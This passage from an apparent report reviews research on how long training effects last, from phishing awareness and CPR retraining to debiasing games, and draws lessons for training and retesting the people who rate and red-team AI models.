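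*The effect of testing versus restudy on retention* (Rowland, 2014) combined 159 comparisons from 61 studies and found that recall tests help retention more than recognition tests. According to Karpicke, the benefit is also more reliable when people retrieve more than about 75% of the material. But easy retrieval teaches less, and repeated tests right after study do little compared with tests spread out over time. A course for raters might therefore work better with a test at the end of the day than with one right after the last slide. It could also keep testing until every rater has caught each kind of fault at least once. Some memory experiments use a similar rule to make sure that people have something to retrieve.

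### A decay curve that is too flat

If taking a test strengthens memory, a researcher who tests the same people repeatedly is also retraining them. The resulting curve will understate how quickly people forget when they aren't tested.

Karpicke describes a 1937 demonstration of this by Hanawalt. People studied line drawings and reproduced them from memory immediately, or after a day, a week, a month or two months. The scores showed the usual forgetting when different people drew at each delay, but people who drew every time forgot little or nothing. Seeing their own drawings again may have helped them, but a researcher with only the second set of results would have concluded that people hardly forget drawings.

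Testing the same people repeatedly can make a training gain seem to last much longer than it does. In an invented example, the gain has a half-life of 30 days, and each test restores half of whatever the person has lost. People who take no tests keep 50% of the gain at day 30, 25% at day 60 and 12.5% at day 90. People tested on all three days show 50%, 37.5% and about 34% of the gain. A researcher who used the last figure would calculate a half-life of 58 days, nearly twice the true one.

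The control group's ratings can also change, even without training. In Experiment 1 of the 2021 paper, the Tetris players' ratings of fake headlines fell by 0.27 points over five tests, which is half the size of the training effect.

To keep earlier tests from affecting later results, a researcher can randomly divide trained people into groups and test each group only once, for instance on the day of the course, after 30 days or after 90. Each group needs an untrained group tested at the same delay. It is best not to test people before the course, because trying to answer questions before a lesson also improves learning. If there is such a test, everyone should take the same one. Adding a trained group that takes the test on all three days is also useful, because the difference at day 90 between this group and the trained people taking their first test shows how much the earlier testing contributed.

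Testing a separate group at each delay, as Maertens and colleagues did in most of their 2025 experiments, requires many people. If the true effect fell from 0.5 to 0.25 between two delays, a study would need about 500 people in each of four groups, or 2,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. A longer test would reduce the noise and so the number of people needed, but few developers could spare enough raters. They could instead test the same raters repeatedly and treat the result as an upper limit on how long the training lasts without practice.

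### Rating work without feedback

Raters practise after their training, and the tests in these experiments were fairly short rating tasks. If ordinary rating strengthens the lesson as a test does, the flat curve from Experiment 1 may describe raters better than the steep ones.

Most raters never learn whether a particular judgement was right, but memory research suggests that tests can help even without feedback. Karpicke reports large benefits from tests without any feedback or further study, and the students who recalled the text three times received neither. However, people who recall the same material several times in a row without feedback tend to get about the same share right each time. This practice preserves what they know but doesn't teach them what they missed.

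*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments closest to a rater's situation. Everyone played the game *Bad News* and then rated a dozen posts, but only some people learned after each post whether they had been right. A week later, everyone rated posts again without feedback. Leder and colleagues had planned to use the ratings made straight after the game to measure its effect, but they dropped that plan after collecting the data because they had come to see the rating task as part of the training.

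In the second experiment, with 312 people, those who got no feedback rated false posts 0.35 standard deviations lower than before the game. Their ratings of true posts rose by 0.22, which could have been chance. People who were told only "right" or "wrong" lowered their ratings of false posts by a further 0.35 and raised their ratings of true ones by a further 0.47. Feedback seems to have been especially useful for teaching people which posts to trust. The experiment can't show how much the task achieved without feedback, because every group did it and everyone had rated the same posts before the game.

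An earlier experiment with 191 people found larger benefits from feedback, but participants received praise only for ratings near the ends of the scale, so some may have learned to give more extreme ratings instead of making better judgements.

Ordinary rating is probably weaker practice than these tests. Someone who picks the better of two answers may never think about the course, and choosing is closer to recognition than to recall. Faults may also be rare. If a rater judges 60 answers a day and 5% are faulty, she sees three faulty answers, perhaps one of them sycophantic. If she misses it, she gets no practice at spotting sycophancy that day and may become a little more used to letting it through. Good raters will therefore tend to keep their skill through work, and those who learned least from the course will tend to benefit least from practice.

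Asking raters to explain in their own words what is wrong with an answer would make the work more like recall. It is less clear that ticking a fault on a list would help. Leder and colleagues had some people choose the manipulation technique from a list and then told them the answer. Those people's later ratings of false posts improved less than the ratings of people who were only told whether they were right.

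A developer who can't give raters feedback on their daily work can still give it in a test at the end of the course. Raters who take the test will probably remember the course for longer, in which case their later scores will be a poor guide to how much colleagues who skipped the test remember.

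## Phishing training at two large employers

Phishing training, like rater training, is given to people doing a job, which few participants in the misinformation experiments were. Employers have long used it to teach staff to spot fake emails, which attackers send to make them click a harmful link, open an infected attachment or give away a password. Two studies of this training seem to disagree. Staff at a German public office became much better at spotting phishing in a test and probably kept part of the gain for months. At an American hospital system, employees who had just taken their yearly training clicked on fake emails about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

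### A tutorial at a German public office

Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, tested 409 employees of a state surveying office. Everyone at the office had to attend a three-to-four-hour tutorial on phishing, passwords and general security. Instructors showed example emails, asked the audience whether each was phishing, and explained the right answer. This gave employees feedback on their judgements, which players of *Bad News* do not get.

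The test was voluntary and consisted of 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing. Different people took it each time, so practice could not make the training seem to last longer than it did. The table shows the average sensitivity (d') of the groups that received no reminder.

| When tested | People | d' | Gain over the start | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | | |
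| Straight after | 35 | 2.13 | 1.02 | below 0.001 |
| 4 months | 34 | 1.60 | 0.49 | 0.034 |
| 6 months | 37 | 1.45 | 0.34 | 0.123 |
| 8 months | 54 | 1.39 | 0.28 | 0.155 |
| 12 months | 36 | 1.55 | 0.44 | 0.060 |

The criterion (C) hardly changed, so the tutorial seems to have made people more skilled without making them more suspicious. About half of the gain remained after four months. At six months the difference from the start was no longer statistically significant. Reinheimer and colleagues concluded that the effect had worn off and that staff should get a reminder after six months.

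The reminder may be a good idea, but the data don't show that the effect had gone. With 37 people at six months and 72 before the tutorial, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22, so any difference below about 0.44 would not be statistically significant. The measured difference was 0.34, a third of the original gain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.78, so anywhere from none to three-quarters of the gain could have remained. The researchers would have needed about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a remaining gain of 0.34.

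There is also no sign that anything unusual happened between the fourth and sixth months. Sensitivity fell by 0.15, which is well within chance, although the p-value crossed 0.05 in that period.

The 12-month group did slightly better than the groups tested at six and eight months, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the effect disappeared. Combined, the three groups have 127 people and an average d' of 1.45, again 0.34 above the start, now with a p-value of about 0.05. Perhaps the gain fell quickly to about a third of its initial size and then stayed there, as in a forgetting curve that levels off. A half-life of about four months would also fit the first three follow-ups, but not the last.

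All these comparisons are weakened because Reinheimer and colleagues assigned people to groups at random only within two separate pools. The people tested before and straight after the tutorial came from late sessions, held for staff who couldn't attend in October 2018, while everyone tested later had attended in October. If the October staff were slightly better at spotting phishing to begin with, some of the apparent lasting gain was there before the tutorial. There was also no untrained group at the later dates, so news reports or talk among colleagues could have raised the scores.

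### Four reminders

At six months, four other groups each saw a different reminder and took the test straight afterwards. The first group read an illustrated text, the second watched a video that told the same content as a story, and the third saw two example emails with explanations that appeared when people moved the mouse over certain spots. The fourth read a shorter text with only the advice on detecting phishing. The researchers retested the first three groups six months later, but could match only some people's codes to their earlier answers.

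| Reminder | d' straight after | C straight after | d' six months later (people matched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 1.80 | −0.06 | 1.77 (17) |
| Interactive examples | 1.73 | −0.43 | 1.96 (12) |
| Text | 1.61 | −0.23 | 1.93 (17) |
| Short text | 1.56 | 0.03 | no test |
| None | 1.45 | −0.02 | 1.43 (20) |

(The paper gives some of these values differently in an appendix table. The ones here fit its p-values better.)

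All the reminders except the short text left people significantly better than staff had been before the tutorial, and those three groups were still significantly better six months later. Reinheimer and colleagues recommend the video and the interactive examples but not the ordinary text, although it did about as well at twelve months in their results.

At twelve months, the 46 matched people who had seen a reminder averaged 1.88, while the fresh group of 36, who were trained but had seen no reminder, averaged 1.55. The difference of 0.33 has a standard error of about 0.26, so it could easily be chance. The paper also gives a second set of averages, apparently for everyone who answered at twelve months, whether or not their codes matched. In that set, the reminder groups scored between 1.54 and 1.73, and the groups without a reminder scored 1.55 and 1.60. The reminders may well have helped,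 as the boosters in the misinformation experiments seem to have done, but this study is too small to show it.

Two of the reminders also changed people's criterion (C). Before the tutorial, C was 0.12, meaning staff were slightly inclined to let emails pass. It fell to −0.23 after the text and −0.43 after the interactive examples, both significant shifts towards calling an email phishing. The interactive group's averages correspond to catching roughly 90% of phishing emails but also flagging a third of legitimate ones. The video group's correspond to catching about 83% and wrongly flagging 20%. The video group caught fewer phishing emails but was at least as good at telling the two kinds apart.

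### Sixteen students, five months later

Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing awareness and education*, tried to determine more precisely when people need a reminder. They turned the tutorial into an online course that took about 108 minutes, with exercises that students had to pass to move on. Average sensitivity rose from 1.28 to 2.66 and was still 2.47 after five months, so about 86% of the gain remained. They concluded that people need a reminder after about six months rather than four.

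This is weak support for waiting. Of the 46 students who started, only 16 finished and could be matched across all three tests. They also saw the same screenshots in every test, including the one straight after the course. Repeated testing can preserve a lesson, and some students may have remembered the pictures. The compulsory exercises probably helped too, because students had to pay attention to get through the course.

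Students recognised every link to an unrelated web address, straight after the course and five months later. They did worse on addresses with a small change, such as a missing letter, getting 46% right before the course, 71% straight after it and 42% five months later. These figures are very uncertain because they come from three emails and 16 people, but they suggest that an average can hide the fact that people have forgotten the hardest part of a lesson completely. An AI developer that retests its raters should probably report obvious and subtle faults separately.

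In the last test, at five months, the students missed 15% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged only 6% of the legitimate ones. These error rates suggest that they were somewhat too willing to let an email pass, although Berens and colleagues also worried that they were becoming overcautious again.

### Yearly training at a hospital system

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied employees during their normal work. Over eight months in 2023, UC San Diego Health sent one simulated phishing email a month to each of more than 19,500 employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff. Employees failed if they clicked the link in the email. They knew that such exercises took place, but not when.

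They also had to take a yearly online security course with videos and quizzes, much of it about phishing and similar tricks. Each employee's next course was due a year after their last, so in any month some people had just finished it and others had taken it long before. If the course worked and then wore off, people should have clicked more as the months since their last course passed.

Clicking did not increase with time since the course. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.998 for every additional 30 days (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000). The estimate is very slightly below 1, the value that would mean no change, and the interval practically rules out an increase.

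A developer could see such a flat curve if its training lasted very well, but also if the course had never taught people anything useful, because there would be no gain to lose. The curve would also be nearly flat if the gain disappeared within a few days. Or most employees may have already taken the course several times and reached a level that another year changed little. Ho and colleagues could not compare these explanations directly, because every employee had to take the course, so there was no untrained group.

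In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) randomly assigned staff at an American financial technology firm to lecture videos with a quiz, the same videos followed by interactive exercises, or no training until after the study. Within three months of the training, each of 12,511 people received one simulated phishing email. In the untrained group, 9.8% clicked, compared with 10.6% of those who had only the videos and 10.4% of those who also did the exercises. Trained staff reported suspicious emails slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

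This makes it more likely, though not certain, that the hospital's curve was flat because the course had little effect on clicking. The untrained group had only 462 people, so training could have lowered the click rate by up to about two percentage points without the study detecting it. Because the firm normally requires yearly training, many of the "untrained" staff may also have taken a course the year before.

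Training may have helped with the most convincing emails. Its effect was nine or ten points more favourable for hard emails than for easy ones. The overall test for such a pattern had a p-value of 0.014, but Rozema and Davis describe that result as not significant. Probably fewer than 200 people in the untrained group received a hard email, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

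Ho and colleagues also cite both German studies as evidence that, four or five months after training, people do no better than they did before it. They misread both studies, because Reinheimer and colleagues still found a significant gain at four months and Berens and colleagues found one at five.

### Training people when they click

Many employers also use embedded training, in which anyone who clicks on a simulated phishing email lands on a page that explains the mistake. This is appealing because people get feedback on a real decision right after making it.

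At UC San Diego Health, employees were randomly assigned to five groups. Those in the control group saw an ordinary error page when they clicked. The other four groups saw training pages that were either static or interactive, and either general or about the email the person had just fallen for. Over the eight months, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. This difference is statistically significant (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), but small compared with the differences between emails. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy.

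The 1.7-point figure is an average over everyone in the trained groups, including people who had never seen a training page because they hadn't yet clicked on anything. The effect on those who did see one was presumably larger. But people closed between 37% and 51% of the pages immediately, depending on the type of page, and the median visit lasted ten seconds or less. People completed only 24% of the training sessions. They were no less likely to complete a repeat session than a first one, so they don't seem to have been tired of the training and were probably just busy.

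Among people assigned to interactive pages, those who had completed one later had 19% lower odds of failing than those who had not. Ho and colleagues think the training may be part of the reason. They argue that if careful people were simply more likely to finish any training, completing a static page would also be associated with lower odds of failing, and it was not. This is reasonable, but interactive sessions took more effort to finish, so the people who finished them may have been unusually careful. Each additional static session completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. That could also be a selection effect, because only people who keep clicking get the chance to complete several.

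An earlier experiment found that a training page could do harm. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the employees saw an optional training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and 801 of them clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647. The company assigned people at random, so differences between the two groups of employees are unlikely to explain the result. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given people a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them.

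The same experiment tested warnings at the top of suspicious emails. Employees clicked 3,964 times without a warning, 1,427 times with a short one and 1,289 times with one that listed reasons for suspicion. The warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds, far more than any training in these studies. They had an advantage over training because they appeared on the dangerous emails themselves. The equivalent for raters would be an automatic check that flags doubtful answers, which would help only with faults it could detect.

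A follow-up study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), compared ways of delivering embedded training. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, training brought a small improvement, but people did just as well if they only received emails warning them of consequences for failing again. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists. This differs from the misinformation experiments, in which a video about the threat had no effect and a new explanation of the technique worked best. Participants in those experiments were already looking for manipulation because the researchers had asked them to rate it, whereas someone at work may know how to check a link but not think to do it.

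The newest study, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), explains why an employer's own records can mislead, though it neither repeats nor rebuts the hospital trial. It covers 17 simulated campaigns at a university between 2016 and 2020, with 19,341 employees. Those who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't clicked. Only people who click see the training page, and they would probably click more often than others with or without it, so the difference doesn't show that the page backfired.

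After correcting for this, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click and the page shown after it raise the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The range is wide because it is hard to separate lasting differences between people from the effect of a recent click. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study can't show how much of the increase, if any, came from the page.

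The content of the page seemed to matter. Repeat clicking largely disappeared after pages that appealed to emotions or rules of thumb and after pages that urged people to report suspicious emails. It was slightly worse after pages that showed the email with its warning signs marked. But each campaign paired one email with one page, so with only 17 campaigns it is hard to separate the effect of the page from that of the email.

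An AI developer could have the same problem if it sent only its least accurate raters on a refresher course. They would probably still score below their colleagues afterwards, even if the course had helped. To measure the course's effect, the developer could choose at random which of the weaker raters take it first and compare them with those still waiting.

### Skill in a test and behaviour at work

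The German office and the American hospital system got such different results partly because they measured different things. In Germany, people knew they were taking a phishing test, and half the emails they saw were fake. The emails were shown as screenshots that included the real address behind each link, which at work people see only if they move the mouse over it. Reinheimer and colleagues call this a best case. Hospital staff got one simulated phishing email a month among their ordinary mail, while they were busy with other work, so they could have had the skill and not used it.

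The amount of teaching also differed. The German staff spent hours with an instructor, while the typical visit to one of the hospital's training pages lasted seconds. This helps explain why the pages had a small effect, but not the result for the yearly course, which employees had to complete. Ho and colleagues point out that people who are required to finish a course may still not pay attention to it.

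A click rate also can't stand in for sensitivity, because it leaves out the legitimate emails that people wrongly reject and counts only some of the misses. An employee who leaves half her mail unopened will rarely click on a phishing link, even if she couldn't recognise one. If training makes people click less, they may have become more skilled, more suspicious or just slower to answer their email. None of the workplace studies recorded how often staff ignored genuine messages because they looked like phishing.

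No one in these studies took both an announced test and an unannounced one, so the size of the gap between skill and behaviour is unknown. The nearest evidence is in Rozema and Davis, where trained staff took a quiz on the material and then clicked at least as often as untrained colleagues. But the paper doesn't report the quiz scores, so it isn't clear how much the trained staff had learned.

Raters are between the two situations. They are paid to judge, but they also have to work quickly and consider several qualities of an answer at once, so an announced test could easily make them look better than they are in their normal work.

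A developer could measure the difference by giving the same raters an announced test and placing seeded items in their normal work. Suppose a rater catches 85% of the faulty answers in the test but only 60% of equally difficult ones in her work. She hasn't forgotten how to find them, so repeating the course would add little. She may need more time per answer, or a prompt to check the facts before choosing. If she catches 60% in both and used to catch 85%, retraining makes more sense.

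The seeded items have to be about equally difficult each time. If the hospital system had sent the password email in January and the vacation email in June, its failure rate would have risen from about 2% to 31% even if nobody had forgotten anything. In the study by Rozema and Davis, IT staff rated each email's difficulty in advance on a scale from NIST, the US standards agency, based on how many warning signs the email contained and how well its story fit the recipient's work. Click rates were 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones, so the ratings predicted difficulty, but only roughly. A developer could do better by testing its seeded items on untrained people first, or by randomly varying which raters see which items in each period.

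It should also start seeding before the course, because a flat curve afterwards is hard to interpret without a starting score.

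## Resuscitation training repeated at different intervals

Researchers have randomly assigned people to different retraining intervals for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and rescue breaths given to someone whose heart has stopped. Employers need this comparison to set a training schedule. None of the misinformation and phishing studies made it. They measured how much of the effect remained after one course, or compared people who got a reminder with people who didn't. Most health workers have to learn CPR, but many rarely use it.

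### Four intervals in one trial

In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned nurses to practise CPR every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. The 167 nurses they analysed worked in several departments of a hospital in Sudbury, Ontario. Only 5% met the trial's standard for "Excellent CPR" at the start, according to NOSM (2019), the medical school where Anderson teaches.

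In each session, a nurse made up to three two-minute attempts at compressions on a manikin, while a screen showed how well she was doing and a coach gave advice. She stopped when she met the standard, which required at least 90% of her compressions to be 50 to 60 millimetres deep, at a rate of 100 to 120 a minute, and to let the chest rise fully in between. Even monthly practice therefore came to at most a little over an hour of compressions a year.

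After a year, 58% of the nurses who practised monthly reached the standard, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% every six months and 15% every year. Monthly practice was significantly better than each of the other intervals. The evidence for differences among those three is much weaker. If the groups were roughly equal in size, with about 42 nurses each, even the difference between 26% and 15% could easily be chance.

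The trial can't show that the interval made the difference. Nurses who practised monthly also had many more sessions and had practised more recently when they took the final test. Some of them may also have dropped out. The American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), guidelines on resuscitation education, cites the trial as evidence that people attend less as sessions become more frequent. If the less diligent nurses dropped out of the monthly group, 58% is too favourable.

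These percentages also don't measure how much of their skill the nurses retained. A nurse who slips from 91% good compressions to 89% counts as failing, though she has lost almost no skill. Because so few nurses met the standard at the start, the trial measured how well they acquired the skill as well as how well they kept it.

### The same number of sessions

In *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 475 nursing students to practice sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart. Every student had four sessions and the same amount of practice. Each session began with a test without feedback. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

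| Interval | Compressions, session 1 | Compressions, session 4 | Ventilations, session 1 | Ventilations, session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 61.7 | 90.0 | 18.4 | 88.1 |
| Week | 54.9 | 87.8 | 15.9 | 85.1 |
| Month | 54.8 | 83.2 | 18.1 | 78.2 |
| Three months | 59.6 | 80.6 | 22.8 | 68.1 |

After the same amount of practice, the monthly and three-monthly groups' compression scores differed by less than three points, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that much of the advantage of monthly practice in Anderson's trial came from the extra sessions.

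The daily group scored highest, but its students had only one day to forget before each test, compared with three months for the three-monthly group. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, followed the students for another year. Three months after the fourth session, compression scores had fallen by 0.44 standard deviations among students who trained daily or weekly. Scores had not fallen significantly among those who trained at longer intervals, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. People seem to learn faster with short gaps between sessions but remember better with longer ones, much as *Distributed practice in verbal recall tasks* found for memorised words.

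For the year of follow-up, the researchers randomly assigned students to a refresher every three months, every six months or on a personal schedule. For students on a personal schedule, software predicted when their compression score would fall to the pass mark of 75 and set the next session for that date, keeping gaps between one week and six months. At the end of the year, students on the six-month schedule scored about 0.35 standard deviations lower on compressions than either of the other groups.

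The first gaps the software chose averaged 129 days, but most were close to either a week or six months, so a fixed interval near the average would have suited few students.

Only 225 of the 475 students finished the study, and it was funded by Laerdal, which makes the manikins. *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller difference between intervals. The difference between three and six months was not significant, and the paper suggests that six may be enough. Estimated scores for compression depth were 83% for three months and 75% for six. The confidence intervals overlapped, but more frequent practice may still have helped.

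### From long courses to short practice

Health workers have traditionally taken a CPR course lasting hours or days and repeated it every one or two years. In 2020, the American Heart Association's *Part 6* listed booster sessions among its ten main messages, along with spaced learning, which spreads a course over several sessions. The association's 2025 guidelines recommend boosters after any traditional course and describe spaced learning as a reasonable alternative to a traditional course. They don't recommend a specific interval, and the seven randomised trials they cite for boosters used gaps of one to six months.

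An American Heart Association flyer promotes a programme in which staff practise at work every three months instead of taking a course every couple of years. Practice every three months is probably easier to organise than monthly practice, but only about a quarter of the nurses on the three-month schedule in Anderson's study reached the standard.

European guidelines are less specific about intervals. In *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Education for Resuscitation*, Nabecker, de Raad and colleagues (2025) recommend spaced learning but write that the best schedule "remains uncertain". They consider it reasonable to repeat training at least once a year. In *Education Guidelines*, written for Resuscitation Council UK, Lockey, Yeung and colleagues (2025) recommend spaced learning and devices that give feedback during practice, but don't name an interval. *Education, Implementation,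 and Teams* (Greif, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the international consensus behind the European guidelines, did not review spaced learning again. The last full review of the topic for the consensus was in 2020, with a brief update in 2022.

According to *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, people remember CPR better after spaced training than after a single session, but many of the studies followed participants only briefly and several had a moderate to high risk of bias. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of training in CPR for children, found that as little as two minutes of practice a month might help, but could not link this to patient outcomes. The American Heart Association cites a study in which infant mortality fell after staff began weekly sessions of three to five minutes, but the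 study was observational, so other changes in care may have contributed.

One trial cited in the same guidelines measured knowledge as well as physical skill, which makes it a little more relevant to raters. Ambulance staff learned to resuscitate children either over two consecutive days or in four weekly sessions. Three months later, only the two-day group had lost some of its knowledge.

### Skills that people stop using

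Meta-analyses of skill decay cover a much wider range of tasks. Arthur and colleagues published the best-known one in 1998, using 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reports that Arthur and colleagues found almost no loss within a day and a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more without practice. These losses are relative to people's own performance at the end of training. About half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2% from gaps of more than a year.

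*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. Performance fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month on measures of accuracy and by 0.06 on measures of speed. People who didn't use a skill had lost half their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gain in speed after about 13 months.

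The 6.5-month figure comes from a model in which people lose the same amount every month, so it is not an exponential half-life. In Tatel's earlier estimate, the whole accuracy gain is gone after about 15 months. Individual skills also vary a great deal around the average. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results, and in 28% of all results people performed better after the gap than before it. Most of these improvements came after gaps of a week or less, but Tatel suspects that some people had practised in the meantime or relearned the skill during the retest. If so, the true losses are larger than the averages.

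Skills clearly fade more the longer they go unused. Accuracy may fade faster than speed, although the monthly rates are not significantly different. Tatel found that tasks with more distinct steps lost accuracy more slowly. This may be partly because simple tasks are often laboratory exercises, which people forgot faster than real-world tasks. Fixed sequences, such as taking a rifle apart, faded faster than continuous tasks, such as keeping aim on a moving target, but only on measures that combined speed and accuracy.

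People who had some chance to perform a skill during the gap lost accuracy about 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly than those who had none. Overlearning, or practising beyond the first success, may also help. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found that it improved retention by 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of this benefit, but 87% of the studies they reviewed lacked the information needed to measure it.

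Tatel thinks overlearning works when it makes a skill automatic, which few courses achieve. The nurses in Anderson's trial stopped practising as soon as they reached the standard, so the trial can't show whether a few more attempts would have made the skill last longer.

People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Researchers in the early twentieth century taught themselves to type or juggle, stopped for months or years, and then needed much less practice to get back to their old level. A refresher can therefore be shorter than the original course.

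### Carrying out an attack and recognising a fault

Rating is mostly recognition, because the rater is given an answer and has to notice what is wrong with it. Tatel excluded recognition tasks, such as visual search and spotting particular letters, so the 6.5-month figure does not describe rating. Unused judgement may well fade sooner. When Tatel went back to the older literature and kept only physical skills, the average loss within a week was 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about 1.0 in the broader set that Arthur and colleagues used. But that set included memorising nonsense syllables, so it probably overstates how fast rating skill fades.

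Red-teaming is closer to CPR, although it involves little physical skill. A red-teamer has to choose a possible weakness, build a scenario around it, adapt when the model refuses, and record the steps so that others can repeat them. Someone can recognise a clever attack in a report without being able to carry one out, so a quiz is a poor test of this skill. A better test would have red-teamers attack an unchanged copy of an older model, to distinguish forgetting from techniques becoming outdated as models change.

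The benefits of practice with feedback also seem more likely to carry over to red-teaming than to rating. A manikin measures every compression, and a red-teamer can often see at once whether an attack has worked. Raters seldom find out immediately whether a judgment is right, so monthly practice will probably help them much less than it helped the nurses unless someone gives them agreed verdicts to compare with their own. Even experts' verdicts are less certain than a measurement of compression depth. A retest should also record how long raters take over each answer, because they may make up for lost skill by working more slowly.

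The monthly interval itself probably doesn't apply to either job. During the 2020 study by Oermann and colleagues, only 16 of the students performed CPR in a real emergency, whereas full-time raters and red-teamers use their skills most days. Skill loss from disuse matters more for people returning from long leave or another project.

Raters get little practice at spotting rare faults. A rater who hasn't seen skilful manipulation for months is, for that fault, in much the same position as a nurse who hasn't performed CPR since her last course. A few seeded examples, followed by feedback, could serve as the rater's refresher.

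## Bias and forecasting training that lasted for months

CPR is largely a physical skill. Courses that teach people to avoid reasoning errors are closer to what raters need, and the effects of some have lasted for months after a single session. IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence services, paid for much of this work.

### One game or one video

In two experiments in Pittsburgh, reported in *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a video for about half an hour. One experiment dealt with confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), the fundamental attribution error (explaining behaviour by character and overlooking circumstances) and the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others). The other dealt with anchoring (giving too much weight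 to the first information one receives), projection (assuming others think as one does) and representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks).

In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that showed how biased they were. After each level, experts explained the biases, and players got feedback on their own decisions and some practice problems. The video gave explanations, examples and advice, but no feedback. Everyone answered test questions before the training and straight after it. They were tested again online 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second.

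| Training | Fall in bias straight after (people) | Fall in bias at follow-up (people) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 46.3% (160) | 34.8% (130) | 75% |
| First video | 18.6% (83) | 20.1% (66) | 108% |
| Second game | 31.9% (156) | 23.6% (126) | 74% |
| Second video | 25.7% (82) | 19.2% (66) | 75% |

These effects lasted far longer than those of the misinformation game *Bad News*, which lost more than two-thirds of its effect in nine days. But Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group, so their figures include whatever people learned from taking the tests. The questions were different each time, so people couldn't rely on remembered answers, but they could still have improved through practice with that kind of question.

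Such practice seems to matter. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a similar study by Rhodes and colleagues in which some people watched a video unrelated to bias. They were less biased eight weeks later than right after the video, although they improved less than people who had played the games. If practice accounted for none of the first game's effect on the first day but for 10 percentage points of it at follow-up, the game itself kept 54% of its effect, not 75%.

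Participants also took a quiz on recognising and naming the biases, and at follow-up they had kept only 37% to 54% of their gains on it. They seem to have forgotten the lesson faster than they returned to their old habits, which fits poorly with the memory account of misinformation training. The quiz was also a poor guide to which training worked better. Straight after the training, people who had watched the video knew more about the biases than the players did, but gave more biased answers. A developer that compares courses by asking raters to define sycophancy could likewise choose the less effective one.

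### A disguised test in a business class

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether the first game helped when nobody mentioned bias. Graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, played it for 80 to 100 minutes. In one of their ordinary classes, they also had to decide whether a racing team should start a race or withdraw, and nobody told them that this case was connected to the game. The case made racing look attractive, but comparing two graphs showed that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold.

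Of the 108 students who had not yet played, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had (p = 0.022). The article reports this as a 29% reduction, but its percentages work out to 19%.

It is much less certain that the effect lasted. Of the 125 students who had played in the previous 11 days, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of the 57 who had played 43 to 52 days earlier. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference and took this as a sign that the effect had not weakened. However, the second group chose to race only 9 percentage points less often than the untrained students, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 24. The effect could have disappeared after six or seven weeks, or not faded at all.

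Judging by the published percentages, some of the training's effect may have faded quickly. Of the 50 students who had played no more than three days before the class, 48% chose to race. Of the other 75, who had played 4 to 11 days before, about 63% raced, the same share as after six weeks. The difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.10), but it also fits a forgetting curve, which drops quickly and then levels off.

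Students picked their own session, so assignment was not random. The trained students scored somewhat higher on a test of reflective thinking, but the game's effect remained significant after the researchers adjusted for this difference. The effect was also at least as large when the researchers compared only students who had played within a few days before or after the class.

A bigger problem is that the case's only right answer was the cautious one, so a game that only made students more cautious would have looked just as effective. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, although their lower confidence did not explain why fewer of them raced.

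### Forecasters over a season

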